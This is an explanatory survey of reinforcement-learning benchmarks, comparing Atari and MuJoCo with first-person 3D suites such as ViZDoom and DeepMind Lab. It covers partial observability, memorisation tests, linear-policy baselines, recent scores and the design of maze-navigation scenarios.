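# Benchmarks for Reasoning and Generalisation in First-Person 3D Reinforcement Learning, Compared with Atari and MuJoCo

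## Reinforcement learning, its standard test suites and first-person 3D worlds

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. To compare learning methods, researchers run them on shared collections of tasks. The two dominant collections since the mid-2010s have been games for the Atari 2600 console and simulated robots that learn to run or hop in a physics program called MuJoCo. In a smaller body of work, the agent acts inside a three-dimensional world, which it sees from its own position, as a player does in a first-person game. It has to find its way, remember what has gone out of view and act in places it has never visited.

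In every reinforcement learning environment, at each step the agent receives an observation, which may be an image or a list of numbers, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) presents widely used software built around episodes. Each episode starts in a randomly drawn situation and runs until an end point, such as a lost game. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action given what it has observed. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

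Most methods train on a discounted version of that sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later is multiplied by about 0.37. The published score, however, is normally the undiscounted sum.

### Markov decision processes and partial observability

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) defines an MDP by five parts: a set X of states, a set A of actions, a distribution ρ₀ over starting states, a reward function R(x, a), and a transition function P(x, a) that gives the probability of each next state after action a in state x. "Markov" means that the next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An agent that can see the state therefore doesn't need to remember the past, because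 some optimal policy uses only the current state.

Often the agent cannot see the full state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set Ω of possible observations and a function O that gives the probability of each observation in a given situation. The agent receives only the observation and has to infer the rest of the state.

In an example task, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, facing west or east with equal probability, and can only walk forward. A lamp at the starting point shines red if the agent faces west and blue if it faces east. The two ends of the corridor look the same, each with a grey wall that has one door on the left and one on the right. A reward of 1 is behind the left door at the west end and behind the right door at the east end. Opening the wrong door ends the episode with no reward.

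An agent with access to the state could tell which end it had reached and would score 1 every time. An agent that acts only on its current view must treat both ends the same. If it opens the left door with probability p, its expected return is ½p + ½(1 − p), which equals ½ for every p, so training cannot improve it. An agent that still remembers the lamp's colour when it reaches the doors scores 1.

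The example illustrates a general result, recalled by Castro, that policies that depend only on the current observation are not always optimal in a POMDP. One remedy is to keep a belief, which is a probability for each state the agent might be in. In the corridor, the lamp determines the belief at once and walking doesn't change it. Another remedy is to let the policy depend on a stretch of past observations. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) match the two main commands of *Gymnasium*, the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, to the parts of a POMDP. The "reset" command draws a hidden starting state and returns an observation of it, while "step" advances the hidden state but returns only the next observation and the reward.

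### Atari and MuJoCo

The Arcade Learning Environment (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turns Atari 2600 games into reinforcement-learning tasks using Stella, an open-source emulator of the console. The agent sees the game screen, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with up to 128 colours. It can take 18 actions, made up of nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed. The reward at each step is typically the change in the game's score, and the episode ends when the game does. Papers typically report results on 57 games.

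Agents rarely get the raw screen. The usual preprocessing shrinks the image to 84 × 84 grey pixels, repeats each action for four frames (frame skip), and gives the agent its last four observations together (frame stacking). *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) still follows this procedure. Stacking lets the agent tell which way the ball is moving in Pong, which a single frame does not show. Castro concludes that Atari is strictly speaking a POMDP, and shows that changing the number of skipped or stacked frames shifts scores considerably. At 60 frames per second, the stack spans only about a quarter of a second of play.

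MuJoCo ("Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact") is a physics engine. In the locomotion tasks built on it, a simulated body must move forward as fast as it can. The bodies include a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page fully specifies a typical task, in which the body is a two-dimensional runner. The agent receives 17 numbers, the positions and velocities of the body's parts, and controls six joint torques, each between −1 and 1. The reward at each step is the forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. A cheetah running at 5 metres per second with every torque at half strength earns 5 − 0.15 = 4.85 per step, or 4,850 over the standard episode of 1,000 steps. The humanoid task is similar but larger, with 348 input numbers and 17 torques, according to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page.

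In the half cheetah task, the default observation leaves out how far along the track the robot has run. The agent does not need this information because the track is uniform, so the right way to move the legs is the same at every point.

The DeepMind Control Suite, a second collection on the same engine, caps the reward so that every task's score falls between 0 and 1,000. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) attributes this design partly to the fact that scores on earlier MuJoCo tasks could not be compared with one another.

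*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) lists three advantages of Atari as a standard: the games are varied, people find them hard enough to be interesting, and outsiders wrote them, so researchers could not design them to favour a particular method. In 2015 the Deep Q-Network (DQN) became the first algorithm to reach human-level play on a large fraction of the games. Robot control had no common benchmark until *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced 31 tasks, with the locomotion tasks running on MuJoCo. In the same year, OpenAI Gym put Atari and MuJoCo tasks behind one interface, so researchers could move an agent's code between environments with little extra work. DeepMind later bought MuJoCo and opened its source code.

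Researchers have also kept using both suites out of habit. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found more research use of Atari than of the next eight benchmarks combined, and in late 2026 Delfosse and colleagues still describe it as the most-used benchmark. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* says that the MuJoCo tasks have been used in hundreds if not thousands of papers, but that current methods can solve even the hardest tasks.

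### First-person 3D worlds

In Breakout, the screen shows the paddle, the ball and every remaining brick, and an object's position on the screen is its position in the game. A first-person camera shows only a wedge of space in front of the agent, and walls and furniture can hide objects within it. An object's position and size on the screen also depend on the agent's viewpoint. When the agent turns, the whole image shifts even if nothing in the world has moved, and when it backs away from an object, the object looks smaller.

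The image also doesn't show the agent's position. Two passages of a maze can look identical, and the correct turn depends on which one the agent is in. The agent has to work that out from what it saw and did earlier, perhaps several hundred steps ago, so a stack of frames covering a quarter of a second doesn't help. *Towards Human-Like RL* (2023) uses several tasks, including "watermaze", which tests this memory directly. The agent searches a space for a hidden platform. When it finds the platform, it receives a reward and is moved to a new position. A good agent then heads straight back to where it remembers the platform being.

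Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) argued for moving research into first-person 3D worlds when they introduced *ViZDoom*, a research version of the 1993 shooter Doom in which the agent plays from the screen image alone. They objected that Atari games are two-dimensional, hardly resemble the real world, and use a third-person viewpoint that does not match a mobile robot's situation. They added that the best learning algorithms already outperformed human players at these games on average. After comparing seven game engines, they chose Doom because it was open-source, light, fast and easy to modify.

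The objection about realism is weaker than the one about viewpoint. Doom's graphics are crude, and a footnote in the ViZDoom paper describes the game as properly "pseudo-3D or 2.5D". Beeching, Wolf and colleagues (2019) later argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* that research on reasoning in mobile agents doesn't need photorealistic images, provided that the world is 3D, partly hidden and varied. They built their own tasks on ViZDoom for that reason. They also call Atari "fully observable". Castro's analysis shows that this is too strong, but their contrast still holds, because frame stacking in Atari is meant to recover motion, whereas a maze hides whole rooms from the agent.

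DeepMind released DeepMind Lab at the end of 2016, having already used it in its own research. Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (*DeepMind Lab*, 2016) built it on the engine of Quake III Arena, a game that ViZDoom's developers had considered and rejected, partly because it lacked scripting. The agent receives colour images from its own viewpoint and, optionally, depth and velocity readings. It can walk, sidestep, crouch, jump and look in any direction, and can do several of these at once. The first release had levels for gathering fruit, finding a goal in a maze and playing laser tag against computer-controlled opponents. *Unity* (2018) describes DeepMind Lab as a response to Atari's shortcomings and criticises the Quake III engine as dated.

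A DeepMind Lab level can be a single fixed maze or a generator that builds a new maze for every episode. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) counts both kinds among its 255 levels, of which 18 generate a new map for every episode and 237 are handcrafted. The number of levels is therefore a poor measure of how many places an agent has seen.

A simulator is the program that runs and renders the world. A scenario is a type of task with its own rules and rewards, and a configuration is one instance of a scenario. A suite is a fixed set of tasks together with a protocol for training and scoring.

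| | Atari | MuJoCo | Beeching and colleagues | DMLab-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Arcade Learning Environment | MuJoCo | ViZDoom | DeepMind Lab |
| Scenario | Breakout | Half Cheetah: run forward | Labyrinth: find the exit | Watermaze: find a hidden platform |
| Configuration | The game's fixed start | One slightly varied starting pose | One maze layout | One placement of the platform |
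| Suite | 57 games | The locomotion tasks | Four scenarios | 30 tasks |

A scenario can be as small as ViZDoom's basic one, a rectangular room with a motionless monster somewhere along the far wall. The agent can step left, step right or shoot. It gets 101 points for a kill and loses 5 for a miss and 1 for every action, and an episode lasts at most 300 frames. Kempka and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the latest image, which is enough because there is nothing else in the room to track.

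### How the agents learn

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) divides the field's methods into value-based, policy-based and model-based, and researchers run agents of all three kinds on these suites.

DQN is a value-based method that trains a neural network to estimate q(s, a), the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the estimate moves towards the target r + γ max q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Because the network helps to compute its own target, learning can become unstable. To reduce this, DQN computes the target with a second copy of the network that changes less often, and it trains on stored past steps in shuffled order. DQN suits a joystick with 18 actions but handles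 torques badly, because even three settings for each of the humanoid's 17 joints give about 129 million combinations to compare.

Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of the expected return (the critic). Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), which Beeching and colleagues use, learns from the advantage, which is the return the agent obtained minus the return the critic predicted. If the critic expected 0.5 and the agent got 0.8, the actions it took become more probable. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) works the same way but limits how far one round of updates can push the policy. With the limit at 10 per cent, the setting Delfosse and colleagues use on Atari, raising an action's probability from 0.20 brings no further benefit past 0.22. IMPALA is an actor-critic system for large computing clusters. Many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel, and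 a central learner trains on it, correcting for the copies' slightly outdated policies.

World-model methods, of which Dreamer is the best known, learn to predict the results of each action. Dreamer then trains its actor and critic largely on sequences that the learned model generates, so it needs fewer steps in the real environment.

These methods don't give an agent memory on their own, so researchers usually add a recurrent network, which works with any of them. The network keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and at each step computes a new one from the old one and the latest observation: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ). The policy then chooses actions based on hₜ instead of the observation alone. Duan and colleagues used a recurrent network with 32 long short-term memory (LSTM) units for all the partially observable tasks in their benchmark, and a plain feed-forward network for running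 and hopping. In the corridor, the hidden state would only need to store one bit, for red or blue.

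## What Atari and MuJoCo scores leave untested

An agent can score well on some Atari games without learning to interpret the screen, and on the MuJoCo running tasks without a neural network. Researchers built both kinds of agent to find out what the two suites require. Their results limit what we can conclude from a high score about an agent's perception, memory or behaviour in unfamiliar places.

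### Memorised action sequences

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and in almost all games the emulator is deterministic too. Every episode starts in the same state, and a given sequence of joystick actions always produces the same result. An agent can therefore do well by finding one good sequence and repeating it. Such a policy is open-loop, meaning that it ignores what the agent observes, unlike a closed-loop policy, which responds to each new observation.

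Machado and colleagues used a program they call the Brute to measure how far memorising can go. The Brute records every episode in a tree. Each node stands for one complete history (all the actions and observations since the game began), and each branch for an action the program has tried from there. Because the game is deterministic, one try is enough to learn what an action does at that node. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to calculate the return each action can lead to. It then follows the best path found so far, occasionally taking a random action in case a better path exists. It uses the screen images only to tell histories apart. If two histories differ by one early action, the Brute treats them as unrelated even if they later reach identical screens, so nothing it learned in one carries over to the other.

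The researchers ran the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on each of five games and averaged the scores of the last 100 episodes. They repeated the experiment with "sticky actions", which make the emulator slightly unpredictable.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
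| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic versions, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders but scored clearly lower in the other three games. In an earlier test with a different protocol, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Sticky actions work as follows. Let a be the action the agent chooses at step t, and Aₜ the action the emulator carries out. Then

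Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, and Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς.

Machado and colleagues recommend ς = 0.25, which means that on each frame the emulator has a 25 per cent chance of repeating its previous action instead of taking the agent's new one. If the agent keeps choosing the new action, it takes effect immediately with probability 0.75, one frame late with probability 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19, and two frames late with probability of about 0.05. The average delay is a third of a frame, which hardly affects an agent that reacts to the screen. But if a memorised sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

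The Brute lost most of its points in every game, while DQN's scores barely changed. DQN had therefore scored mainly by responding to the screen. The deterministic scores alone could not have shown this, since the Brute, which ignored the screen, scored well above DQN in Asterix.

Milder remedies are less effective. DQN's original tests began each episode with a random number of idle steps, but the game is deterministic after that, and methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones defeats memorisation but can also ruin good play. In Q*bert, for example, a single wrong hop can throw the character off the pyramid.

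The same researchers also compared DQN with a much simpler learner, which estimates value as a weighted sum of hand-designed features describing patches of colour on the screen. Across 60 games with sticky actions, each method outscored the other about equally often. A score at DQN's level therefore does not prove that an agent has learned a rich visual representation, though later agents score far higher than either method.

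Some high scores also come from play that barely resembles a person's. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes an agent in Bank Heist that collected the same reappearing bonus until time ran out. In Bowling, the agent learned to avoid strikes because training limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so knocking pins down one at a time earned more total reward than a strike. In easy games such as Atlantis, the agent never dies, and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. An equally skilled agent therefore scores about six times as much with a 30-minute limit as with a 5-minute limit.

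### What four frames show

Stacking four frames shows motion that is missing from a single Atari frame. A single frame may also be missing some objects, because the console drew them only on every other frame and the slow fade of 1970s televisions kept them visible in between. The usual preprocessing therefore also merges neighbouring frames to keep these objects in the picture.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, could not identify any game among the 49 in the original DQN experiments that was still partially observable when the agent saw four frames at once. They then replaced one layer of DQN with an LSTM of the same size and showed the new agent only one frame at a time. In Pong, this agent had to carry information forward in its hidden state to know which way the ball was moving.

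On nine standard games, the recurrent agent did about as well as the baseline DQN with four stacked frames. The difference was statistically significant in only two games. The recurrent agent scored higher on Frostbite (2,875 to 519) and lower on Beam Rider (3,269 to 6,923). We would expect this result if four frames already contain nearly everything the agent needs.

Hausknecht and Stone had to modify Pong to make it require memory. In their Flickering Pong, the screen goes blank at each step with probability 0.5. The recurrent agent learned to play it from single frames, using its hidden state to retain information while the screen was blank. They also tested recurrent and non-recurrent agents trained on the nine normal games on flickering versions. Both kinds lost many points, but the recurrent agent kept a larger share of its original score. However, flickering only requires an agent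 to remember what happened a few frames ago.

Newer results show that longer memory does help on Atari, although it matters less than the size of the scores might suggest. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, took a strong descendant of DQN called BTR ("Beyond The Rainbow"), which sees four stacked frames, and added an LSTM that covers the last 160 observations. At four frames per decision, that is about eleven seconds of play. They measured the effect in human-normalised scores:

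(agent's score − random player's score) / (human tester's score − random player's score).

A random player scores 0 on this scale and the tester scores 1. Memory raised the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) by 35.6 per cent.

The most direct use of memory is in Name This Game, where a fisherman periodically gives a diver oxygen. The agent with the LSTM leaves after one delivery and returns in time for the next, while the agent without it often misses deliveries because it can't tell how long ago the last one came. In Venture, the LSTM agent scored 1,818, compared with 1 without the LSTM. Each reward there takes hundreds of steps to reach, and the agent without the LSTM sometimes reached one by chance but failed to learn from it. Clark and colleagues attribute this gain instead to better credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions led to a reward.

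The added part also used a vision network trained on photographs, so memory might not explain the whole gain. The agent still improved, though by less, when a shrunken copy of the screen replaced that network. BTR's results without the added part are more informative about the suite as a whole. With a quarter of a second of visual history, it beats the human tester in 49 of 57 games, and adding eleven seconds of memory raises the count to 50.

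The Atari games that remain hard mostly require long exploration. Researchers often use a "challenging set" of ten: Beam Rider, Freeway, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Pong, Private Eye, Skiing, Solaris, Surround and Venture. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports that reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge takes about 70 decisions, and obtaining the gun in Private Eye takes about 600 decisions in the correct order. In Pitfall!, random moves lose points more often than they gain them, and many agents therefore learn to stand still.

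These games are a serious test of whether an agent can keep trying through long stretches without reward, and first-person mazes test this too. Remembering a room that has gone out of view is a different ability, and an agent could have either one without the other.

### Running without a neural network

Doubts about MuJoCo scores concern perception and representation more than memorised sequences. The agent observes a list of numbers, so it has no image to interpret. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, asked how simple a policy could be and still solve the standard tasks.

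They began with a linear policy, in which each torque is a weighted sum of the observed numbers plus a constant. The half cheetah has 17 inputs and six torques, so its linear policy has 6 × 17 weights and 6 constants, or 108 trainable numbers. They also tried a slightly richer RBF policy, which passes the observation through fixed, randomly chosen sine functions and then through a trained linear layer.

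Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, kept the linear policy and simplified the training as well. Their method starts with every weight at zero. It draws a random change to the weights and runs two episodes, one with the change added and one with it subtracted. The weights then move towards whichever version earned more. A single update combines several such pairs:

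M ← M + (α / bσ) Σₖ [r(M + νδₖ) − r(M − νδₖ)] δₖ

Here M is the table of weights, δₖ is a random change, ν is its scale, and r is the return of one episode. The step size is α, b is the number of pairs in the update, and σ is the standard deviation of their returns. In its fuller versions, the method also puts all the inputs on a common scale and discards pairs in which both episodes had low returns. It uses only the total reward for each episode, so it does not identify which action at which moment earned that reward.

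The table sets these results beside published scores for neural networks trained with TRPO, the forerunner of PPO.

| Task | Linear | RBF | Neural network (TRPO) | Linear, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 | 365 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| Half Cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
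| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

The last column overstates the performance of random search, because it gives the best result over all the settings and the three random seeds that Mania and colleagues tried. The first two columns are more reliable. The plain linear policy comes within 1 per cent of the network on Hopper and Humanoid, and the RBF policy beats the network on five of the six tasks.

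Random search also needs little compute. On Humanoid, it reached an average return of 6,000 in a median of 21 minutes over 100 seeds, running on one machine with 48 processors. Evolution Strategies, a related method that trains neural networks, took 10 minutes on 1,440 processors, and TRPO took about a day. In total processor time, random search used 16 hours and Evolution Strategies used 240.

The target of 6,000 was deliberately set above what a robot can score by standing still. The Humanoid task gives 5 points for every step on which the robot stays upright, so a robot that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. Earlier papers had set their targets at 2,500 and 5,280. Random search also produced robots that just stood still, until Mania and colleagues removed the bonus for staying upright during training. They kept it in the final scoring so that their results would be comparable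 with other people's.

These experiments show that a robot can run well in the standard tasks by choosing its torques with a weighted sum of its observations. It needs almost no perception, because the observations already contain the relevant quantities. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method could build a useful representation from a camera image.

A good linear policy may exist and still be hard to find, so its existence doesn't show that control is easy. Over 100 seeds, random search succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on five of the tasks, but only 20 per cent of the time on Walker. It also did not always match the best neural-network methods. After 10 million steps on Half Cheetah, it averaged 5,024, against roughly 11,500 for Soft Actor-Critic. Mania and colleagues also tried random search on a textbook control problem with three state variables, where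 it needed far more data than a method that first estimated how the system behaves and then calculated a controller.

The learned gaits are also fragile. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that their walker moved well when it started upright and close to its normal stride, but a small push made it fall, and it could not get up. Their swimmer could not turn back after they changed its heading. The standard tasks start every episode in nearly the same pose, and some end the episode as soon as the robot falls, so the agent never practises recovery.

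When the researchers started some walker episodes with the robot lying on the ground, it learned to stand up before walking. The linear policy also learned this, but walked less efficiently. An RBF policy with 500 sine functions performed best, ahead of the neural network. A richer policy therefore helped more with varied starting conditions than on the standard task, though it did not have to be a deep one.

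### Testing where the agent trained

On both suites, researchers normally test an agent in the environment where it trained. For Atari, Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes, with no separate test. They recommend this because many papers had reported the best version of an agent seen at any point in training, which hides unstable learning and biases the score upwards. Toromanoff and colleagues also chose identical conditions for training and testing.

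An Atari or MuJoCo score measures how well an agent has learned a particular game or running task. It cannot show whether the agent would cope with a different layout, because each game normally offers only one configuration. Mania and colleagues likewise regard a simulated MuJoCo task as one instance of a problem, and recommend tuning a method on some instances and evaluating it on others.

Atari researchers have sometimes chosen a method's settings on a few games and then applied the method to the rest. This guards against settings that suit only those few, but the agent still trains from scratch on every game it is scored on.

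Sticky actions rule out pure memorisation in Atari, but they vary only the timing of play, not where it takes place. Whether this randomness can also reveal overfitting in a network that does read the screen is a separate question. Some Atari benchmarks don't use sticky actions at all. *JEDI* (2026) points out that Atari 100K, a popular test of fast learning on 26 games, is still deterministic, and adds its own randomness on three games by varying the frame skip between two and six.

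Atari's game modes come closer to testing agents in new surroundings. The Atari console had switches that changed the rules or difficulty of many games, and Machado and colleagues added these settings to the Arcade Learning Environment. A researcher can now train an agent on one version of Freeway and test it on another, but the usual score tables cover only the default version of each game.

There is also some evidence of generalisation within a single game. Wayfarer, an agent developed by Lintunen and Machado, learns reusable skills that each last many steps. The researchers tested skills it had learned in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge in rooms it had never entered. With two of these skills, the agent still used ladders or ropes and avoided the deadly skulls. These are selected examples, not a systematic test, but they show behaviour that the ordinary score does not capture.

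Researchers can make perception harder in control tasks by giving the agent camera images instead of joint readings. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) uses both forms of the DeepMind Control Suite and allows 500,000 training steps with joint readings and a million with images. Other variants put moving video behind the robot or change the colours and camera angle, so the agent must learn which parts of the picture to ignore. These variants test perception, but they do not require the agent to find its way or remember a place. To test memory in control tasks, researchers usually hide some of the readings instead.

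All these limits come from the suite, not the MuJoCo engine. Memory Maze, a first-person benchmark in which the agent must remember where objects are in a randomly generated maze, runs on the same engine. A result "on MuJoCo" may therefore be for running on a flat track or for navigating a maze.

### The best agents in 2025 and 2026

The best agents now score far above the human tester in most games of the full Atari suite. Clark and colleagues collected scores for 57 games after 200 million frames of training, all with sticky actions. Their table includes Rainbow, a 2018 combination of improvements to DQN, and MEME, a large recurrent agent from DeepMind.

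| Agent | Median human-normalised score | Games above the human tester |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.59 | 19 |
| Rainbow | 1.49 | 40 |
| BTR | 4.20 | 49 |
| BTR with memory | 6.13 | 50 |
| DreamerV3 | 8.33 | 49 |
| MEME | 8.31 | 51 |

Atari scores have risen much faster than the number of games in which agents beat the human tester. DreamerV3's median score is twice BTR's, yet both beat the tester in 49 games. Most of the recent progress has been in games where agents had already beaten the tester. In Asterix, for example, DreamerV3 scores 441,763 and the tester 8,503, which gives a human-normalised score of 53.

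The tester is also a modest standard, although "superhuman" in the Atari literature usually means only better than the tester. Toromanoff and colleagues compared the usual human scores with world records for 58 games and found that the median record was 44 times the tester's level on the same scale. Measured against those records, the best agent in their 2019 study had a median score of only 3.1 per cent, even without the usual 30-minute limit on play.

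Lintunen and Machado also trained Wayfarer for 200 million frames on each of the ten games in the challenging set, again with sticky actions. Its median human-normalised score was 0.69, level overall with DreamerV3 and ahead of Rainbow. No agent in the comparison scored above zero in Pitfall!, and the human tester did at least as well as every agent on five of the games. Wayfarer has no memory beyond stacked frames. Lintunen and Machado list memory among the next things to add.

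Much current research concerns how quickly agents learn. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports mean human-normalised scores at 10 million frames of 3.74 for DreamerV3, 1.08 for Rainbow and 0.25 for DQN. Atari 100K limits agents to 400,000 frames per game, or about two hours of play. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports means on this benchmark of 1.25 for DreamerV3, 0.93 for NASDAQ and 0.91 for MR.Q. The last two are newer agents that do not plan with a world model.

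A few easy games can inflate such means. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as examples. In Boxing, DreamerV3 scores 82 and the human tester about 12, so this game alone contributes roughly a fifth of DreamerV3's mean over the 26 games. Many researchers therefore now prefer the interquartile mean. In May 2026, a world-model agent from *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) set a record on Atari 100K by that measure.

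Agents trained on a single game also outperform current general-purpose vision-language models. In *AtariBench* (2026), these agents ranked first in 14 of 16 games. Each trial lasted 30 seconds and used no sticky actions, so it tested quick reactions more than sustained play.

In continuous control, final scores on the standard locomotion tasks no longer separate the leading methods well, because even the hardest tasks are now solvable. Newer comparisons therefore often measure how much an agent can learn from a small, fixed amount of practice. *Optimistic World Models*, for example, sets limits of 500,000 and one million steps.

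## How a 3D scenario is built to require navigation and reasoning

Beeching and colleagues designed four ViZDoom scenarios that, unlike the standard Atari and MuJoCo tasks, are meant to require memory and to test agents in mazes they have not trained in. The layout varies between episodes, and whatever the agent needs is usually behind a wall. The scenarios are simplified versions of jobs for a household robot, which has to explore an unfamiliar home, find the objects that matter and remember where they are.

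The agent gets no description of its task. It can learn that a red pillar or a suit of armour is important only by touching one and receiving a change in reward.

### Making the mazes

A program generates each maze by running a depth-first search on a grid of closed cells. From the current cell, the search moves to a random unvisited neighbour and removes the wall between them. When the current cell has no unvisited neighbours, the search backs up to the last cell that still has one. Once the search has visited every cell, the maze has exactly one route between any two places, with long winding corridors and many dead ends.

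The program then removes 40 per cent of the remaining walls at random. A maze of 9 × 9 cells has 144 places where a wall could stand between two neighbouring cells. The search must open 80 of them to connect all 81 cells, which leaves 64 walls, and removing 40 per cent of those leaves about 38.

Every wall removed in the second stage creates a loop. An agent can visit every corridor of a maze without loops by keeping the wall on its left, but loops can make this rule lead it in a circle for ever, so it helps to remember which junctions it has passed. However, the extra openings shorten the routes and let the agent see further, which helps an agent that merely wanders.

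### The four scenarios

| Scenario | Goal | Main rewards | What makes it harder | Intended ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | Find the exit | +1 for the exit | A larger maze | Exploring efficiently, recognising the exit |
| Find and return | Find an object, then go back to the start | +0.5 for each half | A larger maze | Remembering the layout |
| Ordered K-item | Collect K objects in a fixed order | +0.5 for each correct object, −0.25 for a wrong one | More objects | Exploring, learning the order, remembering where objects are |
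| Two colour correlation | Collect objects that match the colour of a central totem | +0.1 for each correct object, −0.01 per step | More walls | Finding out the current task and remembering it |

The first three scenarios also subtract 0.0001 per step and end after 2,100 steps. Each step is one simulated frame, so an agent with a frame skip of four makes at most 525 decisions. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019), a study of an agent trained on the four-item scenario, gives the same limit. Doom runs at 35 frames per second, so an episode lasts at most a minute.

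In Labyrinth, an agent that finds the exit after T steps has a return of 1 − 0.0001T, which is 0.95 after 500 steps and 0.90 after 1,000. An agent that stumbles on the exit just before time runs out gets 0.79, while one that never finds it gets −0.21. The return therefore depends almost entirely on whether the agent gets out, even though the stated goal is to get out as fast as possible.

Speed matters more during training because of discounting. *EgoMap* (Beeching, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up paper on the same scenarios, used a discount factor of 0.99. If it applies once per decision, an exit after 500 frames (125 decisions) is worth 0.99¹²⁵ ≈ 0.28 at the start of the episode, and an exit after 1,000 frames is worth about 0.08. The discounted exit reward is therefore more than three times as large for the faster agent, while the undiscounted returns differ by only 0.05.

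Find and return is an open-source version of an earlier scenario called Minotaur. The agent starts beside a green object, searches the maze for a red one and then has to return to the start. The outward half is much like Labyrinth. On the way back, an agent that has stored the layout can go straight to the start instead of searching again. An agent that finds the red object but never returns scores 0.5 − 0.21 = 0.29.

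The mazes in Ordered K-item always measure 5 × 5, and the number of objects sets the difficulty. With four objects, the order is a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere. This order is the same in every episode, so the agent can learn it during training, but the objects' positions change. To finish, the agent must keep track of which objects it has collected. To finish quickly, it should also remember where it saw objects that it could not collect yet.

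Touching an object too early ends the episode. An agent that collects the first two of the four objects and then touches the fourth before the third scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75 before the time penalty, out of a possible 2. The agent therefore has to avoid some objects while looking for others.

In Two colour correlation, a large red or green totem stands at the centre of a 5 × 5 maze full of red and green objects. The agent starts with 100 health points and loses one at every step, and the episode ends when its health runs out. Collecting an object of the totem's colour restores 25 points, while collecting one of the other colour removes 25. The agent should therefore find the totem quickly, note its colour and keep collecting that colour when the totem is out of view. Beeching and colleagues consider this potentially the hardest of the four scenarios.

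The rewards in this scenario do not fit its goal very well. Collecting one correct object every 25 steps is enough to stay alive, but the agent loses 0.01 reward per step and needs an object every 10 steps to break even. An agent that collects one every 20 steps could survive indefinitely while its return fell by 0.1 every 20 steps. The researchers train the agent on this reward but publish the number of steps it survives as its score.

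### The baseline agent and its scores

Beeching and colleagues tested one fairly standard agent on all four scenarios. It receives a colour image 112 pixels wide and 64 high. Three convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, turn the image into a list of features. These go into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The GRU's hidden state consists of 128 numbers, and learned gates control how much of each number is replaced at each step.

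The agent learns with A2C. Sixteen copies play in parallel, and the network updates after every 128 steps. Training lasts 200 million observations, or 800 million frames with the frame skip, which amounts to at least 380,000 full-length episodes. The researchers chose the training settings on Labyrinth and used them everywhere. At each level of difficulty, they trained three agents with different random starting weights.

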